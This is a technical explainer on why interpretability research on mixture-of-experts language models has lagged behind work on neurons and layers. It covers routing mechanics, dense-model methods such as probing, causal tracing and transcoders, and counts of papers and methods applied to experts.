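# Interpreting mixture-of-experts language models: why the study of experts has lagged behind neurons and layers

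## What an expert is, and how it differs from a neuron or a layer

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model uses only a small part of its network to process each word or word fragment. Many of its layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, picks a few of them each time. This design now dominates among openly released models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve open-weight models from the top 63 places of a June 2026 human-preference ranking, and eleven of them are MoE models.

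Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a trained network compute. They first worked on dense models, in which every piece of text passes through all the parameters of every layer, and they usually study single neurons, learned features and whole layers. They began studying experts seriously only in about 2025. Nobody appears to have measured the reasons for the delay directly, so any explanation has to be inferred from what experts are and what researchers found when they did study them.

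### From text to neurons

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (262,000 entries in Gemma 4). Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 2,048 entries in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba that supplies most of the figures here. The model then revises this vector layer by layer. Each part of the model takes its input from the vector and adds its output back in, so at any depth the vector is the original token vector plus the outputs of all previous layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At the end, the model converts the vector into one score per vocabulary entry to predict the next token.

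Each layer of a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has two sub-layers. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The feed-forward network (FFN) transforms each token's vector separately, and this is the part that experts replace. The usual form today, which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write out for experts and dense FFNs alike, is

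$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{h}.$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, the three $W$ are matrices of learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function that lets positive numbers through and brings most negative ones close to zero. A neuron is one coordinate $h_j$ of the middle vector. Each neuron has its own column in $W_{\text{down}}$, so the FFN's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's value $h_j$. According to Elhage and colleagues, a dense FFN typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

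### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer replaces the one FFN with $E$ smaller or equal-sized ones. The router holds one learned vector per expert and takes the dot product of that vector with the token's vector, which gives each expert a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest values, and its output is

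$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x),$$

where $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the set of selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is its routing weight. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, give the formula with the softmax values themselves as weights. Many newer models first rescale the surviving values so that they again add up to one, a step called renormalization.

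In a layer with four experts and $k = 2$, suppose the router gives a token scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax takes the exponentials of these scores, which are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, and divides each by their sum, 11.475.

| Expert | Score | Softmax | Weight without renormalization | Weight with renormalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| B | 1 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.269 |
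| C | 0 | 0.087 | not run | not run |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | not run | not run |

Renormalization preserves the ratio between A and B and only makes the layer's output larger, here by a factor of 1.14. The factor is much larger in a layer with hundreds of experts. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) measured it in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The eight selected experts out of 256 together hold only 0.182 of the softmax, so renormalization multiplies their weights by 5.5 on average. Turning off renormalization in the trained model lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 27.5 points. A routing weight of 0.1 can therefore mean different things in two models, and comparing raw weights across models is unsafe unless one knows whether each model renormalizes.

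Many layers also contain a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's choices and adds its output to the sum. It is in effect a small dense FFN running alongside the routed ones. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes a layer in the style of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with one shared expert and a sigmoid (a function that maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1) in place of the softmax. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same router but no shared expert.

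Routing sparsity is the share $k/E$ of a layer's routed experts that one token uses, and a smaller share means sparser routing. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open MoE model, uses two of eight experts, or 25%. The newer models in the table below are sparser. The first three rows come from *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) and the last two come from Chen and Yao.

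| Model | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | k/E | Neurons per routed expert | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 2,880 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 768 | none |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 704 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 512 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 512 | 10 | 2.0% | 1,024 | 1 |

### Efficiency and load balancing

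Developers adopted this design to save computation. In a dense model, more parameters mean more arithmetic for every token, but an MoE model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The routed experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hold 32.2 billion of its 35.9 billion parameters, and each token uses about 3% of those 32.2 billion. The idea goes back to 1991, when an expert was a complete network of its own. Fedus and colleagues date its first large success in deep learning to 2017, with a layer of experts inside an older type of language network. They date its spread to 2020 and 2021, when the GShard and Switch Transformer projects replaced the Transformer's FFNs with experts. They also explain that experts are whole blocks because skipping individual weights scattered across a matrix saves little time on chips built to multiply contiguous blocks of numbers, whereas skipping an entire expert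 does save time. The boundaries of an expert were therefore chosen to suit the hardware, and whether they also enclose something a person can describe is an empirical question.

Training also has to keep all the experts in use, which is the purpose of load balancing. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of MoE design choices, notes that without it, routers usually send tokens to a small subset of experts, and only those experts receive the training signal that would improve them. Uneven traffic also leaves some chips idle, because experts often sit on different chips. One common method of load balancing adds a penalty to the training objective, calculated for each expert as the fraction of tokens it receives times the total probability the router gives it. The penalty has little effect if it is too weak, but makes the model worse at predicting text if it is too strong.

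DeepSeek-style models use a different device, a bias $b_i$ for each expert that affects selection but not the routing weight. Applying a sigmoid to the four scores above gives 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 and 0.269. If training has given expert C a bias of 0.3, C ranks at 0.800, ahead of B, so the layer runs A and C, with weights of 0.638 and 0.362 computed from the unbiased values. This makes it harder to infer an expert's purpose from the tokens it receives, because some of those tokens may have been sent there to balance the load across experts.

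A balanced load can also be unequal. Chen and Yao recorded how Qwen3.6-35B-A3B routed 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of computer code. They call the load well balanced because almost no expert goes unused (at most one per layer), yet the busiest half of the experts took 88.8% of the routing on the Wikipedia text. Part of that imbalance probably comes from testing on one kind of text, since training balances the load over a much wider mixture.

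### The three units side by side

From the dimensions Chen and Yao list for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, we can work out how neurons nest within experts and experts within layers. "Layer" here means only the layer's MoE part, without attention.

| | Neuron | Expert | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | One row each of the gate and up matrices and one column of the down matrix: 6,144 weights | 512 neurons, about 3.1 million weights | 256 routed experts, one shared expert and a router: about 0.8 billion weights |
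| How many in the model | About 5.3 million | 10,240 routed and 40 shared | 40 |
| When it is active | Only on tokens that reach its expert, and then to a varying degree | A routed expert: when the router selects it (8 of 256 per token); a shared expert: always | On every token |

The FFN in a dense model is a single pool of neurons with no built-in unit between the neuron and the layer, so any grouping is the researcher's own. In an MoE model, the architecture groups neurons into experts, and the model explicitly turns each expert on or off for every token. This is the main attraction of the expert as a unit, because researchers can study ten thousand experts instead of five million neurons.

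But an expert's activity is also harder to summarize than a neuron's. A neuron's activity on a token is one number, so a researcher can sort a body of text by that number and read the top passages. An expert produces a vector of 2,048 numbers, and it may use mostly different neurons among its 512 on two different tokens, so there is no obvious single quantity to sort by.

### Superposition, and the dictionaries that undo it

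Neurons can also be hard to interpret, because some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Other neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one concept. For example, image-recognition networks contain neurons that fire for curves and little else.

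The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features (patterns in the input, each stored as a direction) into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored additional ones along overlapping directions. Overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, and the network can filter out much of the noise.

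This suggests that experts might be easier to interpret than dense FFNs, because each expert processes only some of the tokens and may need to represent fewer concepts. Bricken and colleagues give a reason for caution, using the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, that never coincide and that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and gives the other three equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. The example concerns neurons and not routing, but it shows that sparse activity alone does not guarantee one meaning per unit.

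For dense models, the standard response has been to stop reading neurons and train a dictionary instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and rewrites it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i,$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total of the $f_i$, so that only a few are above zero for any token. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries on eight billion activation vectors from a layer of just 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. A transcoder has a similar structure and a different target: it receives the input of a sub-layer and predicts the output through a few features. An SAE thus describes what a vector contains at one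 point in the model, while a transcoder stands in for the computation between two points.

### Three questions about one expert

"What does this expert do?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

One way to describe an expert is by which inputs reach it. The router determines this, so one can find out by recording its selections, without looking at the expert's output. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) treats this as a problem in its own right. The layer's formula does not require experts to divide inputs by topic, although the word "expert" suggests a specialist in medicine or law.

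It can also mean what the expert writes to the residual stream, the vector $g_i(x)E_i(x)$. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert's output may still be close to zero, so they measure an expert's activity as the routing weight times the length of the output vector. In the worked example, A has a weight of 0.731 and B has a weight of 0.269, but if B's output vector is five times as long as A's, B moves the residual stream almost twice as far.

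Or it can mean what the model's output would be without the expert, which subtraction does not determine. If B is removed from the example and the router picks the next-ranked expert, C, renormalizing over A and C raises A's weight from 0.731 to 0.881. The output then loses B's contribution, gains C's, and includes more of A's. The routers in later layers receive a different residual stream and may select other experts.

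Changes of scale like A's can account for most of an apparent effect. When Chen and Yao halved the number of active experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from eight to four with ordinary renormalization, MMLU accuracy fell by 4.65 points. When they ran the same four experts but divided their weights by the softmax total of the top sixteen, which keeps the layer's output from growing, accuracy fell by 0.35 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Which experts were active still mattered a great deal. With eight experts active throughout, giving them equal weights raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text by about 50%, while replacing them with eight random ones raised it by 1,667%. Because this test changed the router's choices in every layer at once, it doesn't show how much removing any one of the model's 10,240 routed experts would affect performance.

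## The neuron-level and layer-level methods developed on dense models

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers studying dense models settled on a handful of methods for finding what a neuron, a layer or a learned feature does. Researchers studying experts borrow most of them. Each method relies on some assumption about the network, for instance that every neuron has a value on every token, or that a small change to a vector has a small effect later in the network. Routing breaks some of these assumptions, so some methods carry over to MoE models much more easily than others.

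### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is French, from a model's activations. A probe on a whole layer can show that the layer contains the information, but not which neurons hold it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore limited the probe to $m$ neurons and varied $m$.

The simplest version starts from a set of tokens with labels, $y=1$ if the token has the property and $y=0$ if it doesn't. The researcher records the value $h_j$ of every neuron on every token and ranks the neurons by the difference between the two averages:

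$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\right|.$$

The researcher then keeps the top $m$ neurons, fits a logistic regression to those alone, and tests it on unseen text. Herbst and colleagues use this version. Gurnee and colleagues used the mean difference only as a first filter, then either searched for the provably best set of neurons, which is feasible only for small $m$, or started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest coefficients.

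The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the property) and recall (the share of tokens with the property that the probe flags). A high F1 at $m=1$ suggests that one neuron tracks the property. If F1 starts low and climbs with $m$, the property is probably spread over several neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 properties in seven dense models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many neurons picked out a phrase such as "social security" almost perfectly in the test data, but also fired for a wide variety of unrelated phrases in a larger body of text. Adding the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed, as superposition predicts. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text.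 Holding one French neuron at zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8%. The same test raised the loss by only 0.2% in the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with the smallest model's 12,000, so a neuron can detect French very well even when the model barely depends on it.

Probing results are also easy to over-interpret. If a probe for "living female soccer player" scores low with one neuron ($m=1$) and high with three ($m=3$), the cause could be superposition, but the model might equally have dedicated neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player" that the probe combines. A neuron can also score well as a detector of a rare property yet fire mostly on other things. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations (most of the rest were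 section headings). Suppose a neuron fires on 950 of 1,000 title tokens and on 10 of 1,000 other tokens, for an F1 of 0.97. In ordinary text with 100 other tokens for every title token, it would fire on about 1,000 other tokens for every 950 title tokens it fired on.

Ranking neurons by mean difference assumes that every neuron has a value on every labelled token. A mixture-of-experts model does not compute the neurons of unselected experts, so a neuron's two averages can cover only the tokens that the router sent to its expert.

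### Labelling neurons with a language model

Sparse probing can only find concepts that someone thought to test, whereas automatic labelling starts from a neuron and uses a language model to describe it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) did this for GPT-2, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions. The procedure, outlined in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, uses two helper models. An explainer receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description. A simulator, often called a "scorer" in later work, uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on a piece of text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

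Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than human ones, and the technique worked less well on larger models.

A label can score highly and still be inaccurate. EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for labelling features, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the GPT-2 labels. One checked whether the neuron fired on all the text that fits its label and on nothing else, and the other checked whether the neuron had a causal role in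 how the model processed the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no causal effect.

Labelling is nonetheless routine in 2026, though mostly for dictionary features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the pipeline to millions of these features and proposed new scoring methods. But *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues that SAE features can get similar scores whether the underlying model is trained or has random weights. This result is a strong reason to check labels by intervening on the model.

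The pipeline assumes that a unit's activity is a single number for every token. The activity of a neuron inside an expert is still a single number, but it is missing for some tokens. A missing value could mean that the neuron had nothing to respond to or that the router picked other experts.

### Reading vectors as predictions

The model gets its final vocabulary scores, called logits, by normalizing the residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary entry. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, performs this last step early. It takes the vector $v^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$ and computes

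$$\ell\text{ogits}^{(\ell)} = v^{(\ell)}\, W_U,$$

as though the model had to predict the next token from what it has worked out so far. Applied to each layer in turn, it shows roughly where in the network the eventual answer emerges.

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this assumption often fails even in dense models, and that the logit lens didn't produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models. On one example passage, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The tuned lens addresses this by training a small correction for each layer before applying the unembedding matrix $W_U$.

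Direct logit attribution asks how much one component's output contributes to the score of one token. Because the final residual stream is a sum, one can multiply each term separately by the token's column of $W_U$. The obstacle is the final normalization, which depends on the whole sum. The usual solution, as Herbst and colleagues write it, is to replace the normalization with a linear approximation around its actual input:

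$$A_{v\to t} = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{linear}}(v)^{\top}\, W_U[:,t].$$

With the divisor held fixed, the attribution correctly divides the logit among the components, but it doesn't predict how the logit would change if one were removed. Suppose two components write $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, the normalization divides by the length of their sum, which is 5, and token $t$'s column is $(1,1)$. The logit is $7/5 = 1.4$. If we hold the divisor at 5, the first component contributes 0.6 and the second 0.8. But if we remove the second component, the length falls to 3 and the logit falls to 1.0, a drop of 0.4 rather than 0.8.

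The same multiplication works for a single neuron, using its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to neurons that fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence and found that these neurons make most capitalized tokens more likely and most lowercase ones less likely. The lowercase tokens with the largest increases included "amazon" and "wordpress". This suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses, a use that a label based only on the input would leave out.

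Both methods still largely work with routing, because each selected expert's weighted output is one more term in the sum. They were still in use in 2026, and Herbst and colleagues apply them to experts.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which internal states a model relies on to recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times:

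1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", with three times the spread that token vectors normally have. The model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue.

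If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in the three runs, the total effect of the noise is $P - P_*$, and the indirect effect of the restored state $h$ is $P_{*,h} - P_*$.

Averaged across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, or nearly half. The new finding was that the effect was concentrated in middle layers, well before the model reaches the end of the prompt. Restoring only the FFNs' contributions at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. When the FFNs were held at their corrupted outputs, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so those states seem to work through the FFNs above them.

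Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer FFNs recall facts about a subject, and tested this by changing one FFN matrix to rewrite facts. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. However, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer achieved 99.6%, so the success rate alone is weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact. Their better argument is that the edits also carried over to rephrased prompts without disturbing unrelated facts.

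Copying an activation from one run into another is now called activation patching. It measures the full effect of a change, so it doesn't require small changes to have smooth effects. It does assume that the same components operate in every run, which is always true of a dense model. In an MoE model, the noise can change the router's choices, so an expert that ran in the clean run may not run in the corrupted one, leaving no activation to replace. Restoring the output of a whole MoE layer avoids this problem at that layer, although later routers may still make different choices.

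### Dictionaries at scale and attribution graphs

Dictionaries grew quickly after Bricken and colleagues' work on a small model in 2023. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. These dictionaries don't show how the model gets from one feature to the next, so in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs. The nodes of such a graph are features active on one prompt, and the edges are estimates of how strongly each feature influences another.

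Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for this work, set out the equations. First, a transcoder replaces each FFN. Its encoder turns the FFN's input $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ into a sparse list of feature activations, $z_\ell = \sigma(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}h_\ell + b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one, so the estimate of the FFN output at layer $\ell'$ is

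$$\hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell\to\ell'}_{\text{dec}}\, z_\ell + b^{\ell'}_{\text{dec}}.$$

This saves the dictionary from having to learn the same feature again at each layer, which keeps the graphs smaller.

The second step is to run the prompt and freeze the attention patterns and the remaining nonlinear operations at the values they took. What lies between two features is then linear, and the strength of an edge is

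$$a = \mathbf{g}^{\top} J\, \mathbf{f},$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the direction that the earlier feature writes, $\mathbf{g}$ is the direction that the later feature reads, and $J$ is the matrix that carries a change from one place to the other. Finally, the researcher drops weak nodes, groups the rest by meaning, and tests the groups by changing them in the real model.

Birardi and Paulo built a graph of 1,182 features for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, a small dense model, which answers "Austin". Their automatic procedure placed 458 of the features in eight groups, such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". To test the groups, they took the same prompt for cities in 49 other states, suppressed the features of the original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model's answer changed to Austin in 40 of the 49 cases. Groups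 put together by a human changed it in 38 cases, and random features from the same layers in none.

Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the success rate was 73%. This is somewhat generous, because it counts the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair, at a strength chosen by search, but random features given the same treatment succeeded only 0.7% of the time. The method generalized unevenly, redirecting 78% of pairs for book authors but only 19% for painters' first names.

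Attribution graphs still require a lot of time, computing power and storage. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph by hand. Draye and colleagues needed 17 hours on eight H100 chips to train a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter model. The transcoder's training data, the stored activations for 300 million tokens, would have taken up about 20 terabytes without compression.

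The graphs also rest on the strongest assumptions of any method here. Using a transcoder assumes that a single dictionary can approximate the layer as one fixed function. An MoE layer still gives one output for each input, but the weights it uses depend on which experts the router picks, and there are about 400 trillion ways to pick 8 experts out of 256. The edges also depend on the assumption that small changes have smooth effects. That assumption fails when a slight change in a token's vector makes the router swap one expert for another, and a gradient doesn't capture the swap.

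### Do dictionaries beat plain neurons?

Researchers moved from neurons to dictionaries of learned features because they thought neurons were too polysemantic to be useful. Learned features do score as more interpretable in automatic labelling. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) broadly challenged the view that neurons are too polysemantic to be useful, following two earlier papers that got good results from plain neurons.

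They made the comparison fairer to neurons in two ways. A neuron in a modern FFN can take large positive or negative values, and the two often mean different things, so they counted each neuron as two units. They also kept only the most active units on each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer, much as a transcoder does. They compared these neurons with public transcoders for dense models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

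| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching each layer's output | Transcoders better |
| Matching the model's predictions when the substitute replaces the FFNs | Neurons better, after training a linear correction |
| Sparse probing with one unit, 113 tasks, Gemma 3 4B | Neurons better on 70, transcoder on 18, 25 ties |
| Top-activating text for 1,500 two-word phrases contains the phrase, Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder 75.6%, neurons 0% |
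| A judge model tells two units apart by their strongest activations | About equal |
| The same, using activations of all strengths | Transcoders better |

Some of the advantage in the second result may come from extra training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear correction partly to match the original model's predictions, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to match the layer's output. Without the correction, neurons did worse than transcoders.

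The two-word phrases also show a limit of sparse probing. Probes on neurons classified the phrases very well, with an average AUC of 0.988 (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). Yet the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. A probe can evidently succeed using a neuron that responds mainly to something else. The transcoder result also depends on how one trains the transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, one design matched 21.7% of the phrases and a simpler one matched only 2.6%.

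Shabalin and Piotrowski claim that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of a single neuron. About two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of the features in one dictionary but 63.8% of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

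The remaining features seem less reliable. In one layer of the same model, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the real FFN respond to small changes in their input, and found a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only 0.05. When the researchers trained a dictionary of a million features twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared both times, and nearly half of those were neuron features. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 units, counting each neuron twice.

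I read this as good evidence that neurons should be the baseline in the later layers of dense models, and weaker evidence that dictionaries are unnecessary.

Transcoders still do better than neurons on narrow concepts and on a unit's weaker activations, and the public transcoders for Gemma 3 also give more complete attribution graphs at practical sizes. Shabalin and Piotrowski relied on automated measures, without systematic human ratings. The 13 transcoders behind their main results all come from dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

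## How far behind the study of experts is, and the practical reasons

Papers about experts often begin by saying that few researchers study them. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, write that most interpretability work concerns layers or neurons and leaves experts underexplored. Herbst and colleagues similarly write that interpretability has struggled to keep pace with MoE models. Neither paper gives figures, although Hu and colleagues cite three studies of layers and neurons as examples. The claim can be checked by comparing when each method was first applied to dense models and to experts, or by counting papers.

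### When each method reached experts

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used activation patching to restore the outputs of whole FFNs in a dense model. About four years later, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) did the same for the contributions of single experts in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. If an expert ran in the clean run but not in the corrupted one, they counted its contribution to the corrupted run as zero. Earlier in 2026, Hu and colleagues used a less direct test, in which they slightly changed the router's scores and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

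One method for ranking neurons scores each neuron by how much the log-probability of an answer changes when the researcher adds or removes that neuron. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper on neurons and its extension to experts to 2025. Sparse autoencoders were applied to experts later. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses dictionary features to measure how specialized experts are.

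The table compares the paper that established each method with the method's earliest known use on experts. An overlooked earlier use on experts would shorten a gap, so the gaps are upper limits.

| Method | Dense models | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 2021, Elhage and colleagues | 2026, Herbst and colleagues | 5 years |
| Activation patching | 2022, Meng and colleagues | 2026, Lu and colleagues | 4 years |
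| Sparse probing | 2023, Gurnee and colleagues | 2026, Herbst and colleagues | 3 years |
| Labels written by a language model | 2023, Bills and colleagues | 2026, Herbst and colleagues | 3 years |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023, Bricken and colleagues | 2026, *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* | 3 years |
| Change in log-probability | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years |

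The study of experts has lagged in the methods that researchers borrowed from dense models, but not in routing counts, which have no dense counterpart. OLMoE's developers released their open MoE model with an analysis of which subjects and vocabulary each expert receives. However, early routing studies often had discouraging results, and Lasy and colleagues describe attempts to assign each expert one coherent domain as generally unsuccessful.

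Researchers also suggested that MoE models might be easier to interpret well before they tested the idea. Herbst and colleagues trace the suggestion to 2022, and the first test they cite, on toy models, is from 2025.

### Counting the papers

Nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability papers by the unit they study. The nearest substitute is a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, which lists more than 200 papers and labels each with the main part of the model it concerns. Adding up the labels in the April 2026 version gives roughly these totals:

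| Main object of study | Entries |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | 84 |
| FFN and attention together | 37 |
| Attention | 36 |
| Neuron | 35 |
| SAE feature | 18 |
| FFN | 12 |
| Token embedding | 11 |
| Expert | no such category |

The last row does not mean that there are no papers on experts. Zhang and colleagues say that their survey focuses on dense models, and their example search terms include "Neuron" and "Circuit" but not "expert" or "routing". They also place at least two studies of experts under FFN. One is a 2024 paper on skipping unimportant experts to save computation. The other, from 2025, identified a few "super experts" whose removal badly damages a model's logical reasoning. Both come from work on efficiency, where engineers had a practical reason to ask which experts matter. The table does fit the claim that experts were a minor topic, since Zhang and colleagues could sort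 more than 200 papers in 2026 without needing a category for them.

Zhang and colleagues expect many dense methods to carry over to MoE models with some adaptation, and they list router states, routing decisions and expert activations as natural things to study. They also ask for new methods that take routing into account. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) argues, however, that many methods for locating knowledge in dense models, such as circuit analysis, don't adapt easily. Experience so far falls between these two views. Herbst and colleagues only had to drop the tokens that never reached the expert to apply sparse probing, but Lu and colleagues had to define an expert's contribution before they could patch it.

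An earlier review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), discusses MoE as a design that might make models easier to take apart. It suggests that single experts may become interpretable if there are enough of them and each is active rarely enough. It also warns that many attempts to train models with interpretable activations have reduced performance and allowed superposition to return. The review explains why dictionaries are hard to apply to some parts of a model, using attention heads and features spread across several layers as examples. Those examples don't include routing, although Mixtral had been public for about a year by then.

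### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The overview of MoE interpretability in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* cites eleven works: one from 2024, six from 2025 and four from 2026, even though the paper itself appeared in March 2026. These counts are only a rough guide to how the subject has grown, because reference lists favour recent work and some of the 2025 papers circulated as preprints in 2024.

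At least three papers on the ICML 2026 programme deal with experts or their routing, and Herbst and colleagues' paper is in the main proceedings. The 2026 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics and its European chapter each had at least one more. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a group of experts that stays active across subjects, and *Specialization through Collaboration* (2026) examines experts that tend to be active together. The second paper claims to be the first systematic analysis of how experts collaborate, which suggests that this research is still new.

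Some researchers have tried to build interpretable experts instead of studying existing ones. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) redesigned the router to favour experts with more interpretable activations, and *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) continues this line of work. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) is part of a separate effort to build feature dictionaries that use routing.

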